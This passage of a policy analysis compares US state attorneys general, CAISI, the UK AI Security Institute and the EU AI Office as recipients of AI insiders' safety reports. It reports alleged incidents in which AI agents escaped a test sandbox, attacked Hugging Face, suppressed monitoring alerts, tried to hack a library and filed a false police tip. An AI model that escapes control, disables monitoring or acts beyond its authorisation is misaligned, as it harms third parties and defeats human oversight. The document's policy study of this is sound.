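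It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute knows about the companies' internal work. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. The institute says that its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches. Both statements can be true if companies explain their safeguards and general methods but withhold the details of training. The institute would then be well placed to check a report about what a finished model can do, but much less able to check a report that something went wrong in training.

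It also struggles to compete for staff. Employees other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

The EU AI Office has the firmest access but a fairly small team to use it. In July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its safety unit at 36 people. The commissioner's earlier reply put it at more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the separate compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

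That may still be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, where Ganz is head of AI policy. The report found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office has been able to compel evaluations only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how well it can use that power. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reporting from September that the technical know-how for enforcement was still being built. For now, the main reasons to think the Office can judge technical reports are its staff's backgrounds and its right to see the models.

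### Attorneys general and the case for hired experts

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that California's attorney general and OES both need access to specialised expertise to evaluate catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. It said the state's agencies must build this expertise, which implies that they did not yet have enough. It also wanted the two offices to work closely together on emerging threats and possible breaches of law.

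Ganz and Koch go further in their July 2026 guide, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). Their checklist includes technical expertise as a requirement for any agency that receives disclosures about AI, including attorneys general's offices, OES and federal regulators. They warn that an agency without it may respond weakly.

These recommendations come from people who work on the problem, and they do not measure the size of the shortage. Neither the institute nor the guide counts the technologists whom attorneys general already employ. The two works may not be fully independent, since, according to the guide, the institute has featured Ganz's work.

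An attorney general could reply that the office does not need its own expertise in AI. Prosecutors already bring cases about medical fraud and complicated financial products, and they hire doctors and forensic accountants to explain the evidence. At the start of an investigation, they need to know only enough to justify a demand for documents. The company's records may then provide much of the technical analysis, because they can contain assessments by the people who built and tested the model. The insider is also likely to be an expert who can explain the records.

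This reply is a good one for many disclosures. If a company told the public that its model had passed a test but, according to an internal report, it failed, the office can demand the records first and find an expert later. The guide's requirement would allow this, since an agency may have "ready access" to expertise instead of its own specialists. Technical bodies also buy in help. The Institute for Progress budgets for contracts and grants worth 10% of CAISI's staff and overhead costs, to bring in specialised knowledge the center lacks.

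Hiring an outside expert works less well when time is short. Suppose an insider calls on Thursday to say the company will release the pathogen model on Friday, or that an AI agent has escaped its test environment and is still running. The first person to handle the report has to decide within hours whether it is urgent, probably before the office could find an expert, check for conflicts of interest and sign a contract. That person also has to know which kind of expert to call. SB 53's 24-hour deadline for companies to report the most urgent incidents suggests the legislature expected some cases to move this fast.

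A reader with no technical background who treated every alarming report as an emergency would soon exhaust the goodwill of whoever had to respond, but treating none of them as emergencies would be worse. "Ready access" to an expert would have to mean that the expert has already agreed to take the reader's calls.

Hiring experts later can also weaken the office's demand for documents. If the choices that Martino Lena describes matter as much as the results, a lawyer who asks for "all safety test results" may receive a complete and truthful answer that leaves out important facts. A specialist would know to ask about abandoned tests, limits on computing power, which versions of the model the company tested and why it stopped testing. The office can send a second demand, but by then the company may have released the model.

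The comparison with medicine has other limits. A medical expert can usually compare a doctor's actions with an established standard of care. Standards for AI developers are less established, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still setting out its view of the most urgently needed technical practices. Two honest experts might therefore disagree about whether a company tested its model enough. Many of the people who know the most also work for the companies or own shares in them, so an office may struggle to find an expert with current knowledge and no conflict of interest.

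A good expert without access to the model could still judge whether the transcript is plausible and whether the instructions would work, which may be enough to justify further investigation. The expert would need access to find out how often the model gives such answers or whether the planned safeguards would prevent them, and the attorney general would first have to obtain that access from the company.

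Insiders can get some of this help before they report. According to Ganz and Koch, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders help choose independent experts and ask them questions anonymously. An insider who does this may send a clearer report and be surer that the concern is serious. But the service is for questions that do not reveal confidential information, so the experts would judge a description of the problem, and the office would still have to judge the transcript.

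## Power to demand answers and to change what a company does

Once an office has received the pathogen report and found it credible, it still has to act on it. It may need to demand information, because the insider has seen only part of what happened. It may need to order a change, such as a delayed release or a stronger safeguard. It may also want to punish the company, mainly so that other companies take more care. These are separate legal powers, and an office can have one without the others. If it can only fine the company, a fine imposed two years after a dangerous release will do very little about the release.

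| Recipient | Demand information | Order a change | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Investigative subpoena, which a court can enforce | Only by persuading a court | Through a court: up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, or $2,500 per violation of the state's unfair competition law |
| Other state attorneys general | Investigative subpoena | Only by persuading a court | Through a court, under their own consumer-protection laws |
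| California OES | Receives the reports that SB 53 requires | No | No |
| CAISI | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to the model | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An attorney general has to win in court before a company must change anything. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can require changes by its own decision, which the company can then appeal.

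### What an attorney general can use

An investigative subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, issued before any lawsuit. California's attorney general can send one without asking a judge. If the company objects or hands over too little, the office has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks contempt only if it defies that order. A company can therefore usually delay compliance for a while.

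An insider can make it harder for a company to delay by identifying the specific records to demand. A company asked for all records of dangerous incidents can argue about what counts as dangerous, but it has little room to argue if the demand is for a report written by a particular team in a particular week.

Attorneys general who want to change or punish a company's conduct mostly rely on laws that predate modern AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and cities and states have used it against polluters and, more recently, manufacturers. Neither law mentions AI, so an attorney general has to persuade a judge that the law applies to the case.

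SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect them. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the law forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. The penalty section does not authorize the attorney general to stop a release.

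The duty to follow a framework may be the most useful of these to an insider, but the company writes the framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and manage risks from using models internally, but it does not specify what the thresholds should be. A company that promises very little can therefore follow its framework easily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check it.

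In an early accusation under SB 53, reported in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). A violation could have cost the company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The watchdog had to rely on what OpenAI published, but an insider might know what the company had actually done.

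### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big test of an attorney general's powers over a frontier lab came from an incident the whole industry already knew about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, which his office made public in September. The office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

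The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, left out or removed safeguards while testing them, and told the public that the tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

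According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says OpenAI responded to the office's subpoenas with only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

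Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The gap between 27 and more than 80 doesn't prove concealment, because OpenAI may have published the more serious incidents and left out minor ones, or the two counts may use different definitions of losing control. The gap matters more to the claim of deception. If OpenAI told customers that its tests were closely supervised, more than 80 losses of control would make that claim hard to defend, even if most of them did no damage.

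Outsiders did not have the higher figure until OpenAI gave it to the attorney general's office. The investigation produced this important fact, but apparently not the records needed to understand it. A lawsuit helps in getting such records, because both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge settles their disputes.

### What the state wants, and OpenAI's answer

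The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the alleged public nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and give up profits from those practices. The civil penalty would be $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each misleading statement, or each person a statement reached, the total could be far higher. Either way, the order to change its practices and the claim on its profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty for a single incident.

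OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

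The claim that the problem is common has some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This helps OpenAI if a judge compares it with its competitors, but a judge could also decide that the whole industry's practice is inadequate.

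The nuisance claim is the less predictable part of the case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court largely upheld a public-nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021, a California trial judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can point out that the harm at Hugging Face was limited, since Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. The complaint describes a continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet, citing similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since the break-in.

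### Where SB 53 comes into the case

The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although that is the state's law on frontier AI and carries much larger penalties per violation.

The most likely explanation is that SB 53 is poorly suited to the incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That follows from the law's definitions. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the remaining kind of critical safety incident requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident to OES.

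The framework duty is a closer fit. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, says the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. If that document is part of the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, the same failure could also violate SB 53. The state might then face a dispute over whether the promised monitoring concerned catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53 frameworks. The state avoids that dispute by treating the broken promise as deception.

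The attorney general could still use SB 53 indirectly, in a case under the Unfair Competition Law. That law covers "unlawful" practices, and California courts often let a plaintiff use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. This route would help the attorney general because the Unfair Competition Law clearly allows a court to order a company to change its practices, which SB 53's penalty section does not.

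### The evidence behind the complaint

Much of the technical evidence in this complaint was already public, so the attorney general's lawyers did not need to test a model to write it. OpenAI acknowledged in a report published on 26 August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In October it reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone reports that the complaint uses the two later publications against the company.

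METR's independent investigation of how the agents behaved seems to matter too. The complaint says that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR had published both figures in August. Without its investigation or one like it, the state would have had to reconstruct the behaviour of hundreds of agents from logs, which its subpoenas do not seem to have obtained.

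The case shows that lawyers can build a lawsuit quickly once engineers have explained what happened, but not that an attorney general's office can investigate an AI incident on its own. The engineers here worked for the defendant and for a nonprofit that the defendant had allowed to investigate. A company that expects its reports to be used in a lawsuit may publish less next time, which would make insiders a more important source.

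Insiders have only a small visible role in the complaint. It quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but the warning is about AI development in general, not the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and the public learned of it from OpenAI. A confidential disclosure may still have helped the investigators, but the office would have good reason not to reveal it, since that could expose the employee.

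The case doesn't yet show much about what happens if a company stops cooperating altogether, but it does give some idea of the timing. Almost four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the lawsuit, and a final judgment could take years. In the meantime, OpenAI's own decisions have had the quickest effects. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, five days before the subpoena, and resumed on 1 October.

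### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California's attorney general also has power over OpenAI that he doesn't have over other labs, because OpenAI began as a charity and he supervises charities in the state. The company therefore needed his office's consent when it restructured its for-profit business in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the result as a binding agreement that required security commitments. The commitments include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model.

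Under the agreement, something that worries an OpenAI employee may also be a breach. An employee who knew that the committee had never reviewed a dangerous model, or had seen only part of the evidence, would have something specific to report to the attorney general even if no statute covered the danger. The lawsuit's first page doesn't cite the agreement, so it isn't clear that the state is suing to enforce it. The agreement could still help the state show what OpenAI had promised.

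In May 2026, before the break-in, the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that a coalition of more than 50 organisations had asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. The coalition mostly wanted to protect the charity's mission and assets, not the security of models.

### Other states and private plaintiffs

Other states acted before California. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI in early August telling it to preserve everything related to the break-in. Such a letter takes almost no effort to send, and a company that destroys records after receiving one may be in serious trouble later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, five weeks before California's.

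An insider outside California may therefore have an attorney general close to home who is willing to investigate. Every state has some kind of consumer-protection law, and at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and adults. Florida's case has a similar legal basis to California's. Its attorney general relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, asks the court to end a public nuisance, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

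These cases burden companies beyond any penalty. Several offices may demand overlapping documents under different laws, and a settlement with one state doesn't bind the others. A company could reasonably object that it has to satisfy many lawyers who disagree about what safe testing requires.

Private groups can also use California's Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over their agents' unauthorised actions. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists actions including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits can ask a judge to order changes, but they can't issue an investigative subpoena before suing or seek civil penalties. They must also show that they lost money or property,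 which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

### Federal efforts to override state law

Congress could take away much of what California's attorney general can do under SB 53, and some of its members have tried. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes the attempts up to December 2025. In May 2025, House leaders added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and Congress removed it in July. In November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a similar provision proposed for the annual defence bill, and Congress passed the bill without it.

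The administration has also tried to act without Congress. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, asked whether state AI laws were preventing companies from offering telecommunications services, which a federal statute forbids. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that AI is an information service and that the commission therefore has no authority to regulate it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge to block it.

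SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi noted that it had inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. An override remains possible, and its effect would depend heavily on its wording. The ban that Congress rejected in 2025 covered state laws addressing AI. A similar ban would threaten SB 53 but might not affect the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every kind of business, so the suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

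Insiders could lose more than the attorney general would if Congress overrode the whole statute, including its protection for covered employees, without passing something like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The attorney general could still sue over deception, but a safety researcher could no longer safely report a danger that didn't involve deception.

### CAISI and the UK institute

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have none of the three powers. If an insider tells either body about a dangerous test result, that body can ask the company for the result and for access to the model, but the company can refuse.

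AI safety institutes can sometimes get answers without legal powers, because a company often has its own reasons to cooperate. It may want to fix the problem, or to avoid a public dispute with a government that is also a customer. A voluntary request can also be much quicker than a subpoena, since nobody has to establish a legal basis. But the company's reasons to cooperate are weakest when it has something to hide, which is also when an insider is most likely to report outside the company.

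The federal government has stronger tools, such as export rules and its choice of suppliers, but parts of government other than CAISI control them. CAISI could give those offices a technical opinion on a model, and they would decide what to do. In Britain, ministers could ask Parliament for new powers if a company refused to cooperate, although that would be far too slow to help with the report that prompted the request.

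### The EU AI Office

The AI Act formally gives all three powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through the EU AI Office. The Office has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the European market before August 2025 comply.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to provide the documents the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to check its compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. The Office can request access through the company's software interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An attorney general who wanted to test an unreleased model would need the company's consent or a court order.

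Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. It can also fine a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 600 violations of SB 53.

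The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A fine in the first four months would have been surprisingly quick. For now, the power to demand information and access is probably more useful than the power to fine, since the Office can use it soon after receiving a report.

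### A serious danger that breaks no law

The hardest case for all of these offices is a company that has obeyed every rule and told no lies but is about to do something dangerous. Suppose the insider behind the pathogen report is right, but the company honestly concluded its safeguards are good enough.

The insider should first check whether the company is breaking a law. If the company is a large frontier developer and its framework requires safeguards for this capability that the model lacks, it has violated SB 53. The attorney general then has an ordinary enforcement case, although the penalties wouldn't stop the release.

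If the company has followed its framework, California's attorney general must rely on general law. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unfair" practices as well as unlawful ones, and a nuisance claim doesn't require a breach of another statute. The office could argue that releasing the model would endanger the public and ask a judge for an emergency order. It would have to show quickly that it was likely to win, using expert evidence about a model it might never have seen, before anyone had been harmed. The suit against OpenAI is based on an actual break-in, and its outcome is still uncertain. I expect most judges would refuse an emergency order on the pathogen report alone.

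The more realistic course is to send the company pointed questions in writing and pass the report to an office that can test the claim, as SB 53 allows.

CAISI and the UK institute can start work even if the company has broken no law, so their lack of legal power matters less than usual in this case. Either could ask to test the model that week. If the test confirmed the insider's fear, a company acting in good faith might well strengthen its safeguards before release. But a company that disagreed with the result could release the model anyway.

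The EU AI Office has the clearest authority here. Article 92 lets it evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk. American attorneys general have no equivalent power.

The Office's powers may not cover the model while it is unreleased, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to deal with serious risks that arise from development, so the Office could argue that some of its powers apply before release. A company that never offered the model in Europe would have a strong counterargument.

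OpenAI itself has asked California to close part of this gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August the company proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not a model that gives a novice working instructions for a pathogen.

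## Holding trade secrets, hazardous information and classified material

An insider might attach a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen. A leak could create the danger the insider was trying to prevent, so the office that receives the file has to decide how to store it, which staff may open it, and how to show it safely to a biologist.

### Different rules for different secrets

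A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so the recipient has to keep it confidential. The ordinary practices of a law office or regulator are usually enough for this. Dozens of officials can read about a company's training methods without much harm, as long as none of them passes the information on.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from trade-secret liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The product engineer who attaches internal test results to a report of a false safety statement would have a good defence if the company sued over the trade secrets. The company might still fire the engineer, and the immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

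Hazardous information should have far fewer readers, because every extra copy of a pathogen recipe adds to the risk of a leak. Often no law restricts who may read it. Under the definitions in Obama's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), the US government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. A company's private test of its own model usually won't qualify, however alarming the result. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produced it. The recipient therefore has to make its own rules for the transcript, such as a short list of named readers and a computer with no internet connection.

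A person may read classified material only if they have a security clearance, which is a government's formal decision that they may see such material, and need the information for their work. The material has to stay in approved rooms and on approved computer systems. An insider who gives it to someone without a clearance may be committing a crime, even if the recipient is an elected attorney general and the danger is real.

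### SB 53's confidentiality rules

The attorney general can refuse a public-records request for a covered employee's report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. The exemption doesn't bar the office from publishing a report or quoting it in a lawsuit. It also doesn't cover the product engineer's report, which falls under section 1102.5. For that report, the office would have to rely on the Public Records Act's general exemption for investigation files and complaints to the attorney general.

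California's attorney general may pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The clause doesn't require any particular action after that, such as removing dangerous details, using a secure channel or checking how the recipient will store the file. An official could consider the risks and still email a full report to a legislative committee.

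That list of risks omits the employee's confidentiality, although the attorney general must protect it in the yearly summary. Other records laws apply once a report leaves the office. A federal agency must follow the Freedom of Information Act, the legislature has its own open-records law, and each law has different exemptions.

OES has a stricter duty. It must take "all necessary precautions" to limit reports about a company's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect those reports from unauthorised access. SB 53 sets no equivalent rule for the attorney general, who receives the insider's transcript. That transcript is probably far more dangerous than the company's summary of the pathogen risk from internal use, which OES must protect. The legislature may have been thinking only about the documents it was forcing companies to hand over.

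Prosecutors in the attorney general's office are used to handling sensitive information, such as sealed evidence and the names of informants. California law also makes it a misdemeanour for state investigators to divulge confidential business information that they obtained by investigative subpoena, except for uses such as court testimony. But that rule doesn't cover information that an insider sends in.

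Litigation also makes hazardous information harder to contain, because the defendant's lawyers, expert witnesses and court staff may all need copies of the evidence, and a judge decides what to seal. For the pathogen report, the state's lawyers would do better to rely on an expert's statement that the instructions work than to file the instructions themselves.

Before California passed SB 53, Bullock and Arnold (2025) commented on a draft of the state's report on frontier AI. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on what insiders sent. They argued that this would also benefit companies, because their trade secrets would be less likely to reach competitors. SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing hotline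 but sets out few of these procedures.

### How a state attorney general can get a clearance

Under Obama's order, state officials can get federal clearances only if a federal agency sponsors them and finds them eligible. The order covers elected state officials and state law-enforcement personnel, so an attorney general and at least some of the office's staff could qualify. Clearances normally go no higher than Secret. For Top Secret material or the most tightly restricted programmes, the sponsor must find that the applicant has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need".

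A governor who signs a non-disclosure agreement can receive access to classified information without a background investigation, but can't delegate that access. Attorneys general have no such exemption. Background investigations often take months, so an attorney general who applied on the day a report arrived would probably get the clearance too late.

The office also needs somewhere to read and store classified material. A state site cannot hold material classified above Secret unless a federal agency runs the site full time. The Department of Homeland Security, or an agency it designates, must inspect, accredit and monitor the site. Many states have a room and computers approved for Secret material at a fusion centre, where police and federal analysts share intelligence about threats. An attorney general's staff might be able to use these facilities instead of building their own.

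The head of a federal agency can authorise disclosure of classified information to someone who isn't cleared if it is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. An agency that already knew about a dangerous model could therefore brief a state attorney general within hours, but neither the insider nor the attorney general can authorise the disclosure.

State election officials have a much easier path to security clearances. PolicyRisk's *Information Sharing with State Election Officials*, a summary of the federal statute, explains that the Director of National Intelligence must help eligible state election chiefs get clearances up to Top Secret when they take office. The National Association of Secretaries of State reports that most of these chiefs and their essential staff hold Secret clearances, and many hold Top Secret. A similar arrangement could probably work for a few people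 in each attorney general's office, but Congress does not seem to have created one for AI risks.

A president can also revoke access to classified material. *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information* (Trump, 2025) lists people who the president had decided should no longer have it, including Letitia James, New York's attorney general. A state would therefore be wise to have more than one cleared official.

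A clearance might also make an attorney general less free to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called access a "mixed blessing" because it brings a duty not to share the information with people who aren't cleared. Under the 2010 order, whatever a federal agency gives a state office stays under federal control, and state disclosure laws don't apply to it. An attorney general's main power is to sue in open court, and the office couldn't quote classified material in a complaint without federal permission. In most cases against a company, its own unclassified records would be far more useful.

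### Secure handling at the technical bodies

CAISI has better access to secure facilities than a state office does, mostly through other agencies. Testing under its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. When the taskforce started in 2024, its members came from agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the defence, energy and homeland security departments.

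ExecutiveGov also reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. Those models are themselves hazardous, so the experience should help CAISI handle the pathogen report. If a question touched on classified weapons research, CAISI could ask a cleared specialist at another agency. CAISI's official task list still mentions only unclassified evaluations, so it may depend on its partners for much of the classified work. The number of its own staff with clearances doesn't seem to be public.

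The UK AI Security Institute is part of a science ministry, but it has had close ties to the security services from the start. The advisory board of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Recruits go through security checks, and some posts require a higher clearance. An institute scientist with a hazardous transcript could therefore consult colleagues who hold security clearance.

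Article 78 of the AI Act requires the EU AI Office to protect trade secrets, including source code. Its staff may request only data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. The same article protects public and national security interests, which gives the Office a reason to restrict a transcript about pathogens, though it doesn't specify who may read one. Under the European Commission's security rules, officials may see classified information only if they need to know it and, above the lowest level, have a formal authorisation based on a clearance from their own country. The Office has no close equivalent of the NSA to turn to, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

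### Insiders on classified contracts

Insiders with classified information can't lawfully disclose it through most of these routes. AI companies work for defence and intelligence agencies, and an employee on a classified contract might see a model behave dangerously inside a classified system. The employee can't lawfully send the details to California's attorney general just because SB 53 lists that official as a recipient. Even if the attorney general had a clearance, the federal agency in charge of the material would decide who needed to know it. The lawful federal route for a contractor's employee is usually the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. This internal watchdog has cleared staff who can also direct intelligence matters to the congressional intelligence committees.

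A rule in SB 53 also gives way when it "strictly conflicts" with a term in a developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract required the company to dismiss anyone who discussed the project outside an approved group, the company could argue that this term overrides SB 53's ban on retaliation. The employee could reply that an ordinary promise of confidentiality doesn't require the company to fire anybody, so the company can both keep the promise and obey SB 53. The word "strictly" supports the employee, but a court would have to decide.

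The clause also covers unclassified contracts, so it may affect more people than the problem of clearances does. A confidentiality term in a contract to supply an ordinary office chatbot might displace part of SB 53, and an employee may never have seen the contract. The clause doesn't affect Section 1102.5, which predates SB 53, but a state law can't authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets.

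These restrictions may not cover everything the insider knows. If the same model gave pathogen instructions in the company's commercial testing, that result doesn't become classified merely because the Defense Department is also a customer. The insider may be able to report it to the attorney general without mentioning the government project. Separating the two could be difficult, and a mistake could have serious consequences, so the insider should first consult a lawyer with a security clearance.

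Reporting to a foreign body doesn't solve the problem. The EU's whistleblowing directive leaves the rules on classified information in place, so American or European secrets can't lawfully be sent to the AI Office. In Britain, workers lose the usual whistleblower protection for a disclosure if making it is an offence, as unauthorised disclosure of official secrets can be.

### The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026

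On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

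*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress on this kind of mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The discussions had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

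The public learned little at first. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, and that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The offices didn't identify the affected systems or describe the weaknesses.

Companies, not insiders, made these reports, but an employee with the same finding would have faced the same choice of recipient. The attorney general would have been a poor choice, because the office couldn't have repaired a weakness in the mathematics and each new reader would have added to the risk of a leak. SB 53 might not have protected the employee either. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a model to do something like carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and discovering a weakness probably isn't enough.

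There was good reason to withhold the technical details, because anyone who learned how to exploit the weaknesses could attack systems that hadn't yet moved to newer cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on their own move, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with their critical systems done sooner. A detailed public warning in the summer would have helped attackers long before most organisations could have protected themselves.

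### When secrecy buries a report

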